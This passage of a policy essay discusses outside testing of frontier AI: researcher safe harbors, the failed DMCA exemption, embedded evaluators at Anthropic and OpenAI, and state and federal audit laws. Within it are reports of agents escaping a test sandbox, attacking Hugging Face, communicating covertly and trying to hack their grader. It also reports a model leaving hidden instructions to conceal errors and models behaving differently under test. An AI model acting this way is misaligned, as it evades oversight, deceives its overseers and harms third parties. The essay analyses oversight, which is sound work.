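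The framework meets the main legal demand of 2024. Under HackerOne's guidance, a company should not decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith, and it cannot withdraw the protection retroactively. The framework protects researchers' accounts less fully. An exemption from the terms of service should make a suspension harder to justify, but HackerOne does not provide for independent vetting or a formal appeal. If the two sides disagree about good faith, HackerOne tells them to consult best practices.

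Adoption is also optional. The older statement applies to new programs by default, but a company has to switch on the AI version. Doing so doesn't change which systems a program covers, so a developer could display the AI safe harbor badge while excluding its most capable model. Anthropic is a HackerOne customer, but customers don't have to adopt the AI framework.

### The request for a copyright exemption

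Researchers also asked the US government to remove part of the legal risk. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the advice of the Copyright Office, can exempt certain activities from section 1201. A 2023 petition sought an exemption for research on bias in generative AI, and the proposal grew to cover "trustworthiness" research on other harmful outputs. Its supporters included HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and academic researchers, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* (2026). Klyman and colleagues also list Senator Mark Warner and the Justice Department's computer crime section as supporters.

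The final rule, published on October 28, 2024, did not include the exemption (Federal Register, 2024). Opponents had argued that the wording was too broad and could harm software markets generally, and that supporters hadn't shown which technical locks they would need to bypass. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which the Copyright Office must consult, disagreed. It thought section 1201 did not cover most of the activities in question but might cover certain prompts, and it believed the researchers who said the law discouraged them.

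The head of the Copyright Office accepted that the research mattered but found that researchers' problems came from the companies' control over their own platforms, not from section 1201, so an exemption would not solve them. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office telling reporters that the proposal was "not within the scope of 1201". The Librarian urged Congress to consider the question.

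Researchers lost the exemption, but the Copyright Office indicated that common AI research techniques do not violate section 1201, as Alger (2024) explained in *US Copyright Office states common AI research does not violate DMCA*. However, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* warns that the section probably still prohibits breaking encryption for research unrelated to security, and that other anti-hacking laws continue to apply. These laws matter because researchers blocked by a platform sometimes open new accounts or use proxy servers to continue, according to HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*.

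The ruling strengthens the case for a voluntary commitment. If the main obstacle is a company's power over accounts, the company can remove that obstacle on its own. A new round of exemptions is under way, with first comments due on December 7, 2026, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. But even a successful petition would not change the CFAA or the companies' terms of service.

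### Attackers who pose as researchers

Companies worry that criminals will claim to be researchers. But protection under a legal safe harbor depends on what people did, which a court can examine afterwards, not on whether they call themselves researchers. Someone who uses a chatbot's answer to attack a hospital has broken both the law and the disclosure rules, so the company can still sue.

The same reply works less well for accounts, because the model may already have given a dangerous answer by the time anyone examines the researcher's conduct. Registration reduces the risk, because an attacker would have to join or impersonate a recognised institution, and that institution would be responsible for the access it granted. But strict registration excludes some of the people the proposal was meant to help. An artist working alone, as in the Midjourney case, would have struggled to pass the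 first check, which asks for an academic or research affiliation.

Klyman and colleagues argue that safety testing creates no additional risk, since foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway. This is too strong, because a hostile government may have specialists who can find a jailbreak unaided, but an amateur may depend on one that a researcher has published. Disclosure rules therefore need a waiting period. Longpre and colleagues are more cautious and concede that the trade-offs need more empirical study.

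A company could reduce the danger by protecting researchers' accounts while leaving the filters on. Researchers would then get a harmful answer only when they had found a real weakness. An attacker who wrongly received this protection would gain extra attempts, which are useful, but not a model without filters. The 2024 proposal doesn't settle whether the filters would stay on. In some places Longpre and colleagues ask only for protection from suspension, and in others for protection from moderation as well.

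### Models that outsiders cannot open an account for

A safe harbor protects people who already have access. Longpre and colleagues proposed one explicitly for systems already released to the public, and in 2024 that covered most of their concerns. It covers less now that developers release some of their strongest models only to approved organisations and keep others internal.

Protecting researchers who test a public model can still help a little with a restricted one. Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, so a fault that an ordinary user finds in Fable may also exist in Mythos, provided that the answer came from Fable and not from the older model that stands in for it.

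For a model limited to approved users, the difficulty for outside researchers is getting access, and none of Anthropic's access tiers is meant for testing Mythos itself. A promise not to suspend accounts would help a bank's security staff who found a fault in Mythos by chance and wanted to investigate, but not a university researcher without an account. An equivalent commitment for a restricted model would need to admit people whose purpose is to test it, and let someone other than the developer choose them. The partner institutions that Longpre and colleagues proposed could make that choice, though they would have to check security as well as intentions. Harrington and Vermeulen recommended a similar programme with independent mediation, but made the recommendation to policymakers rather than companies. The developer would also have to give up its power to withdraw access at its sole discretion,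 since a tester who can lose access over an unwelcome result has little protection.

A model that stays inside the company poses a harder problem, because outsiders may not know it exists. The public learned of Anthropic's Model 4 through METR's work with the company. A commitment for such models would therefore have to start by requiring developers to notify an independent body, for instance whenever their staff start using a model stronger than any they sell. That body would choose the researchers, and the developer would give them access on its own machines for a fixed period. Developers would insist on confidentiality, as they did with the pre-release testers in Harrington and Vermeulen's study because they feared leaks about what their models could do. Researchers would need a date after which they could publish.

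No developer's existing safe harbor offers anything close to this, and the testing would no longer be uninvited in the usual sense. An independent body would choose the testers, which answers the complaint that developers pick friendly evaluators, but a doctoral student with an odd idea could not just open an account and try it. Outside scrutiny of models kept inside the company has to come from people the developer has given access.

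## The case for evaluators who work inside the company

A safe harbor would have made little difference to an alarming AI incident in July 2026, because it began in one of OpenAI's own tests. During a cybersecurity exercise, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents found an unauthorised way to communicate and kept up the attack for several days, with hundreds eventually taking part, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that they also tried to hack the system grading them.

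Incidents like this are the main argument for embedded evaluation, where evaluators work inside a company for weeks or months with access to its unreleased models, documents and staff. If the most serious dangers can arise while a company is still training or testing a model, people who see only the finished product see it too late. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that many safety researchers think outsiders stationed at OpenAI could have prevented the Hugging Face attack. That is hard to show, since OpenAI's own staff were there and did not prevent it. Outsiders would more plausibly have helped afterwards, by finding out what went wrong. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, did investigate, but their three researchers had only six days on site, according to Mother Jones.

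Training can also produce behaviour that no customer sees. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, while still in training, began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Outsiders can misjudge the pace of progress too. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Someone looking only at public models could see a single jump followed by the old rate, thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but the unreleased models rule that out.

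Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents, as badly behaved as OpenAI's, could hijack computers across the whole internet. This is a forecast by the head of a rival company, but he concedes that Anthropic has had similar, less severe incidents. The case for putting evaluators inside the company does not depend on his timetable.

### What a test before release can miss

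Developers have usually brought in outside testers shortly before launch, after post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm or add evidence to claims about capabilities and safeguards. Such tests can find a dangerous ability in time to delay a release, but the developer may keep changing the model afterwards.

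Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes a safeguard fix that AISI could not properly test. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards, and that its own outside red-teamers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every serious hacking jailbreak they had verified. Because AISI could not properly test that version, the public had to rely on OpenAI's account. An evaluator still working inside the company could have checked the change when OpenAI made it.

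Models also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested, as Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, found in earlier work with OpenAI. Records of a model's everyday work inside the company are harder to fake than its test answers, although a model might also learn that people read them. Training data can settle questions that no test of the finished model can. John Steidley of Palisade Research, another safety organisation, gave the example of a model that scores well on a test of whether it resists being shut down. Only the training data and logs would show whether the developer had trained it to pass that test.

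The largest difference is that embedded evaluators can examine the company's conduct. A pre-release tester can find out whether a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, but not whether managers ignored a warning. Amodei wants evaluators to check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices, according to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express. He admitted that although Anthropic's own risk reports run to hundreds of pages, the company still chooses what to put in them. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Brittney Ball (2026) considers this the most telling concession in his essay.

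Companies take a greater risk by letting evaluators work inside for months than by lending out a finished model. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that companies worry evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. The precautions under discussion in October 2026 included having employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The first could make employees less candid. The second is reasonable, but it quickly uses up the field's few evaluators.

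### Auditing the company as well as the model

Eight months before the companies made any pledges about embedding evaluators, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) set out what a thorough inspection would cover. Its nearly fifty authors included Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, and staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, all of which OpenAI later invited in. Not all of the authors endorse every claim, and some work for organisations that would gain from demand for auditors.

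Under their proposal, outside experts would verify a developer's claims about safety and security, then judge whether its systems and practices meet its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry. They would do this for four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, theft of models or user data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. This is much broader than the auditor's task under the White House accord of September 2026.

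Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company because risk comes from a combination of software, computing hardware and the way people make decisions. A model could pass every test while the company stored its weights carelessly, or let a sales deadline override its safety team. It could also cause harm without ever leaving the company. Auditors would therefore need to see inside models and training processes, learn how the company divides its computing power, read governance records and interview staff. To protect secrets, the company could show the most sensitive material to a few auditors on its premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or have an AI system summarise documents that no outsider may read. (The second method works only if the auditors can trust the summariser.)

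Auditors would also state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion would lapse when those assumptions no longer held, perhaps within days. They would examine slow-changing matters such as safety culture periodically, carry out extra reviews after a release or serious incident, and use automated monitoring for systems that change constantly.

The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust. At AAL-1, which it describes as the peak of current practice and recommends as a baseline for all frontier AI, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, the paper's near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and consider risks across the whole organisation.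 AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

Working inside the company does not automatically bring an evaluator to a higher level. If the company selects the documents and the people, the evaluator still relies on the company, however long the visit lasts. The agreements that followed in the autumn differ most on this point.

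### The pledges of September 2026

In his September 12 essay, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators. The evaluators would verify that the developer keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its training processes and finished models. Alignment is the degree to which a model does what its developers intend. Amodei committed Anthropic to doing this immediately, regardless of what its rivals did.

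The evaluators were the first step in a plan to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. The later steps depend on agreements among companies and then among governments. A company that agrees to slow down needs assurance that its competitors have done the same, and Amodei thought embedded evaluators could provide it. That gives developers a reason to want outside evaluators at rival companies, but the evaluators can provide this assurance only if they can see more than the host company chooses to show them.

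Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on X that independent evaluators with employee-like access were a good idea and that OpenAI would adopt them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

### Faculty and METR at Anthropic

Anthropic chose its first partner within a week. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published on September 18, names Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty's work will include evaluating and red-teaming models, assessing their alignment and testing safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for this work. The arrangement is not exclusive, and Accenture plans to work for other developers.

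Anthropic wrote that embedded evaluators would have access "comparable to an employee's", but also that no standards yet existed for what they should see or how they should report. On October 15 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic's other partnerships were still at an early stage, with more limited access.

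Anthropic's staff may share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture (their internal design). According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the evaluation really needs them. The six evaluators work in isolation from the rest of METR, and even METR colleagues working with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what they see.

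METR was the only evaluator on the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators on the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit on that tier, reviewed the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators on the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may require redactions. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face, the target of the July attack.

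These terms come close to Amodei's pledge, and METR's team probably meets much of what Brundage and colleagues ask for at AAL-2, but the team is small. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because employee-level access gives them more material than they can get through. He still prefers the arrangement to having none. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference is that bank examiners answer to a regulator with legal powers, while METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

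### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI had tried embedding evaluators on a small scale before Altman's pledge. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers could read internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff, but they had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They still found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI told them it had patched those that affected its working safeguards, but they did not verify the repairs.

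On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, it offered unreleased models, checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers.

Six Apollo researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models might covertly work against their developers' controls, which Apollo calls subversion. They will test four claims, which thezvi quotes from the announcement:

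1. training did not give models an incentive to subvert controls;
2. strong tests and red-teaming do not elicit subversion;
3. models have not attempted it during internal use;
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo will receive the relevant code and data, including records from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. It can also question checkpoints directly. Its access is limited to the claims, models and periods it has agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible or would put security or its intellectual property at risk, but not merely because the information is unflattering. Apollo can suggest employees to speak to, but OpenAI chooses which ones are made available.

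METR's first task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. It will sample checkpoints, transcripts of the model's work, and monitoring records from that run. Within those limits, METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments, which gives it the most freedom of the four. A second METR assessment would examine OpenAI's monitors more broadly than the July pilot did, but METR and OpenAI had not settled its scope. OpenAI's description of the work gives no team size or end date.

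Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after post-training. It gets selected models, the tests and their results, supporting documents, and access to researchers who can explain them. OpenAI and Transluce also plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027 to examine how test results influence decisions to release a model.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its researchers will use their own software to monitor training runs, debug unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. Goodfire will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some of them. The work could make OpenAI's models safer, but it is closer to technical consulting than to independent testing, and thezvi likewise compares it to contract work.

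### How far OpenAI's agreements match its pledge

Amodei proposed ongoing access, while Apollo has four months and Transluce has six weeks. An employee can read internal discussions and talk to colleagues freely. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can use Slack, OpenAI's staff messaging system, and that only two of the four seemed to have permission to talk to employees at all (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). She considers interviews important because employees "tell you what you're missing". If an employee outside the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee worried about safety is unlikely to come forward.

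The agreements also leave out most of the job that Amodei described. His evaluators would check whether a company keeps its commitments, and report incidents. As thezvi notes, none of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether the company keeps its commitments, although Transluce's second one would come close by tracking how test results are used in release decisions. Apollo's third claim, about models' behaviour during internal use, could reveal incidents, but only those involving subversion. OpenAI does meet one part of the pledge well, because three of the four assessments cover training, which outsiders have rarely seen.

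OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive" than METR's own proposal. In October METR had outlined an alignment assessment that would survey misalignment broadly and try to establish the worst that a developer's agents might plausibly do. METR also wanted to analyse internal incidents, with Hugging Face as its example. For experiments on unreleased models, its evaluators would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including the training code, as an employee studying similar questions. Under the agreement, METR got records from one training run, and at least the first phase included no general study of incidents.

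Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, wrote that in his last week there he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He says he asked colleagues why these negotiations were happening when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. Balesni is not a neutral witness, but his account is consistent with the terms OpenAI published. He and two colleagues dismissed with him see the agreements as a retreat from the pledge. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, called the METR agreement extremely narrow but considered the four collaborations a reasonable first step.

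OpenAI also calls this a first phase. It told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not yet on the approved list and request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, said the assessors would have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Apollo described the pilot as an ambitious first step towards broader rights.

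The lack of standards is a weak excuse, because Anthropic had given METR much wider access a month earlier without them. The narrow scopes are easier to defend, since a team of six may reach firmer conclusions by testing four precise claims than by having free access to the whole company. But precise claims narrow where evaluators look, and the Hugging Face attack was dangerous partly because nobody had expected it. Of the four evaluators, only METR is asked to search for failures that nobody has specified, and only within a single training run.

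thezvi observed that OpenAI linked the agreements to its White House accord commitments and did not mention Altman's pledge. The agreements plausibly satisfy the accord. If the accord is now OpenAI's standard, the November terms may be close to final. The second Transluce assessment and the METR assessment, which is not yet settled, should show whether access is growing.

### The other developers

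Google, Meta and xAI do not appear to have announced embedded evaluators by early December 2026. Google and Meta took part in a METR study of frontier risks earlier that year, alongside Anthropic and OpenAI. Demis Hassabis, who led Google DeepMind, expressed support for Amodei's proposal, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", but this did not commit him to any policy, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. The accord does not require any of the three to embed evaluators, since a week-long visit from an auditor would satisfy it.

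The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight. The shortage of qualified people makes such control more likely. METR works with both leading developers, and its chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that it was struggling to hire enough researchers. METR could not supply every frontier developer with a team like the one at Anthropic.

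Amodei no longer wants to leave the use of embedded evaluators up to each company. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, makes them one of five principles for legislation on frontier AI.

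## The case for making outside testing a legal duty

Amodei had already put evaluators inside Anthropic when he asked Congress to require them at other companies too. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he welcomed the White House accord but argued that the public would be in danger if even one company broke its voluntary commitments. METR's six evaluators can study Anthropic's training, but they cannot stop a rival's agents from escaping a test.

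A voluntary commitment binds only the companies that make it, and companies that make burdensome commitments may lose customers to companies that don't. In a reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, which thezvi reprinted, Amodei wrote that competitors sometimes sell against Anthropic by advertising looser restrictions on biology. His example concerns filters, but a company would also lose business if an outside test delayed a launch by a month. A law puts that burden on every developer it covers.

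Companies can also drop a promise once it becomes burdensome. Calvin complained that the third version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, abandoned the company's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risks. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He may be right, but outsiders cannot rely on a safeguard that the company is free to rewrite.

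Finally, a developer that volunteers for testing chooses the tester and negotiates the terms. An evaluator who hopes for another invitation is in a poor position to refuse a narrow assignment, and has to bargain for training records unless it has a legal right to see them. Evaluators themselves want this to change. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) describes a letter that the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of testing organisations, published in September 2026 with more than 200 signatures. The signatories called for the conditions of credible evaluation to be increasingly standardised, written into law and enforced.

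### What existing laws require

Most AI safety laws require developers to publish information about their safety work but don't require them to let outsiders test their systems. Most of the duties in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and earn over $500 million a year. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that describes how they use third parties to assess those risks. They must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved with each new model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar.

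A company can meet these duties by reporting that outsiders did very little, much as it could under the Seoul commitments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither state requires independent audits. Advocates pushed for audits in both states, but the provisions did not become law, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

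Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The duty starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the auditor can have no financial interest in the developer beyond the fee, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must also have demonstrated competence, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Wilson Sonsini notes that the developer must hand over everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published. The accord has no equivalent rules.

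However, the audit is narrow. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the law as requiring "an independent audit of compliance" with its section on safety frameworks, and each company writes its own framework. As under the accord, an honest auditor could approve a company that had set itself a lax standard, without anyone red-teaming a model. Illinois therefore requires companies to let outsiders check their conduct, but does not clearly require them to let outsiders test their systems.

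Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. The Act presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Article 55 does not require outside testers, but Article 92 allows the European Commission to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, so the developer does not choose the tester. The Commission can use this power when a company's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. It can demand access to the model, including source code, and since August 2, 2026 it has been able to fine a company that refuses. But the Act does not require the Commission to use this power, so a model could go through its whole commercial life without such an evaluation.

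The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models fills part of the gap. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter commits them to using independent evaluators for models with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or a proper search finds nobody qualified. Signatories also promise to give selected outside evaluators free access after release, including to versions with the fewest safeguards, though how much access is enough remains partly a matter of judgment. They promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow set rules, which is close to the safe harbor that researchers requested in 2024. Signing is optional, and Meta declined, but a company that does not sign must show its compliance another way. The code is therefore backed by a legal duty, which the American promises lack.

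### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a U.S. House bill, would create two levels of outside scrutiny. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026.

The lower level would cover developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years. They would need an annual audit, much like the one in Illinois, of whether they had followed their own frameworks. The auditor would have a right of access to records, staff and systems, but the company could forbid note-taking or require the auditor to read documents on its premises.

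The upper level is for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. They would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by a new Commerce Department official. The IVO would judge whether the company's framework, governance and safeguards were adequate, including for models used only internally. It would report to the official and the company at the same time, at least every six months, and disclose any significant limit on its access. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), an IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

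This is a much stronger mandate than the one in Illinois, because a company could follow a weak framework perfectly and still fail. But the standard would be difficult to apply. The bill treats risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. An IVO would have to compare, say, faster drug discovery with a small chance of an engineered epidemic, and two competent organisations could easily disagree.

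The company would still choose its IVO, and would have reason to prefer a lenient one. The bill would make leniency risky by revoking an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had failed to make adequate repairs.

The drafters left two gaps. Commerce could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them, so a developer that learned to train dangerous models more cheaply could fall outside the law. Trahan's summary contains no protection for researchers who test without an invitation, although members of the public could report serious incidents.

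The bill has not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported that Trahan was reworking the bill that month and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not yet agreed to the changes. The new version would add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, which improves the bill's prospects, but their 56 Senate seats are four short of the 60 usually needed to force a vote, and the president could veto it. Bills also lapse when a Congress ends, so supporters will have to reintroduce this one in January. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reported that none of the three speakers at a December panel on state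 and federal AI rules predicted a comprehensive federal law within a year.

Congress could also make the government the tester. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that developers submit their most powerful models to a programme in the Department of Energy before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Companies would then not choose their own testers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) observes that with roughly five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors. It also warns that a federal testing requirement would be effective only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release. CAISI's present budget would allow it to do only a limited part of that work.

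### Federal law against state law

The drawback of the July bill was preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas, one of which is third-party auditing and verification. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. On outside testing alone, this would have been a reasonable trade, because a federal audit would replace the one in Illinois and the largest developers would also face an IVO. The harm would come later, if the federal scheme proved weak and states could not strengthen it. A June draft had limited its freeze on state laws to three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Utah legislator Doug Fiefia told the December panel that even three years was "a lifetime in AI".

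Trahan has since changed the offer. Her November 19 summary makes the clause a floor, so more protective state laws would survive, though she has not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That leaves open who would decide whether a state law is more protective, which could be hard to judge if, for instance, a state required more frequent audits by less qualified auditors.

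Industry wants a single standard. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its president, Matt Schruers, argues that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most. This is a weak argument about outside testing for now, because only Illinois requires an audit, and only of large frontier developers. It would become stronger if several states required separate audits that the same few qualified people had to carry out. EU and American rules already differ in scope, since the threshold for the EU's strictest duties is a tenth of the American one. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that such details have historically been significant obstacles to legislation.

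The Trump administration has tried to restrain state AI laws without waiting for Congress. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. The Federal Trade Commission has since sought comment on a statement that federal rules implicitly override some state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to do this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

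### Whether promises lead to law

Both the 2023 commitments and the 2026 accord anticipate regulation. The National Law Review suggests that the accord may matter more as a model for regulation than as an agreement, since Congress could keep the accord's four layers and add minimum standards for auditors.

Safety frameworks are the best example of a voluntary practice that became law. In Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish them, and within about two years California, New York and Illinois had made publication compulsory for the largest developers. Some companies helped. Amodei says Anthropic played a key role in California's SB 53 and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but voluntary publication at least did not stop legislators from requiring it.

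Companies promised independent red-teaming in 2023, but the laws in California and New York require only that they describe it. Illinois required audits two months before the accord, so a legislature does not need to wait for companies to volunteer. Voluntary audits may still help the Illinois law work. MultiState notes that the 2028 start gives people about a year and a half to build the necessary auditing expertise, and auditors hired under the accord by the end of 2026 would get a year's practice before then.

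The United States still has no federal AI law, more than three years after the first White House commitments. AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, published in The Straits Times, described a divided and heavily lobbied Congress and an administration that has relied mainly on voluntary pledges and executive orders. No one can know whether Congress would have acted sooner without the pledges. The evidence that officials held off a state law is clearer. In February 2026 the White House wrote to a Utah Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill, which would have required large developers to publish safety plans. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The White House opposed the bill seven months before the accord,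 so it was not using the accord as an excuse. It has offered voluntary commitments in place of such rules.

### Anthropic's draft bill

A company that supports legislation can also weaken it. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess frontier developers and their models, and the developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the findings. Commerce would need an order from a federal judge to stop a model. The draft would also override state rules on third-party audits, so Illinois could lose its audit requirement before the first audit took place.

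Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Under the bill, evaluators could certify themselves, and Commerce could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". With state laws preempted, only Congress could fix this. thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, suspected that the bill was an attempt to pass preemption while Republicans still controlled Congress.

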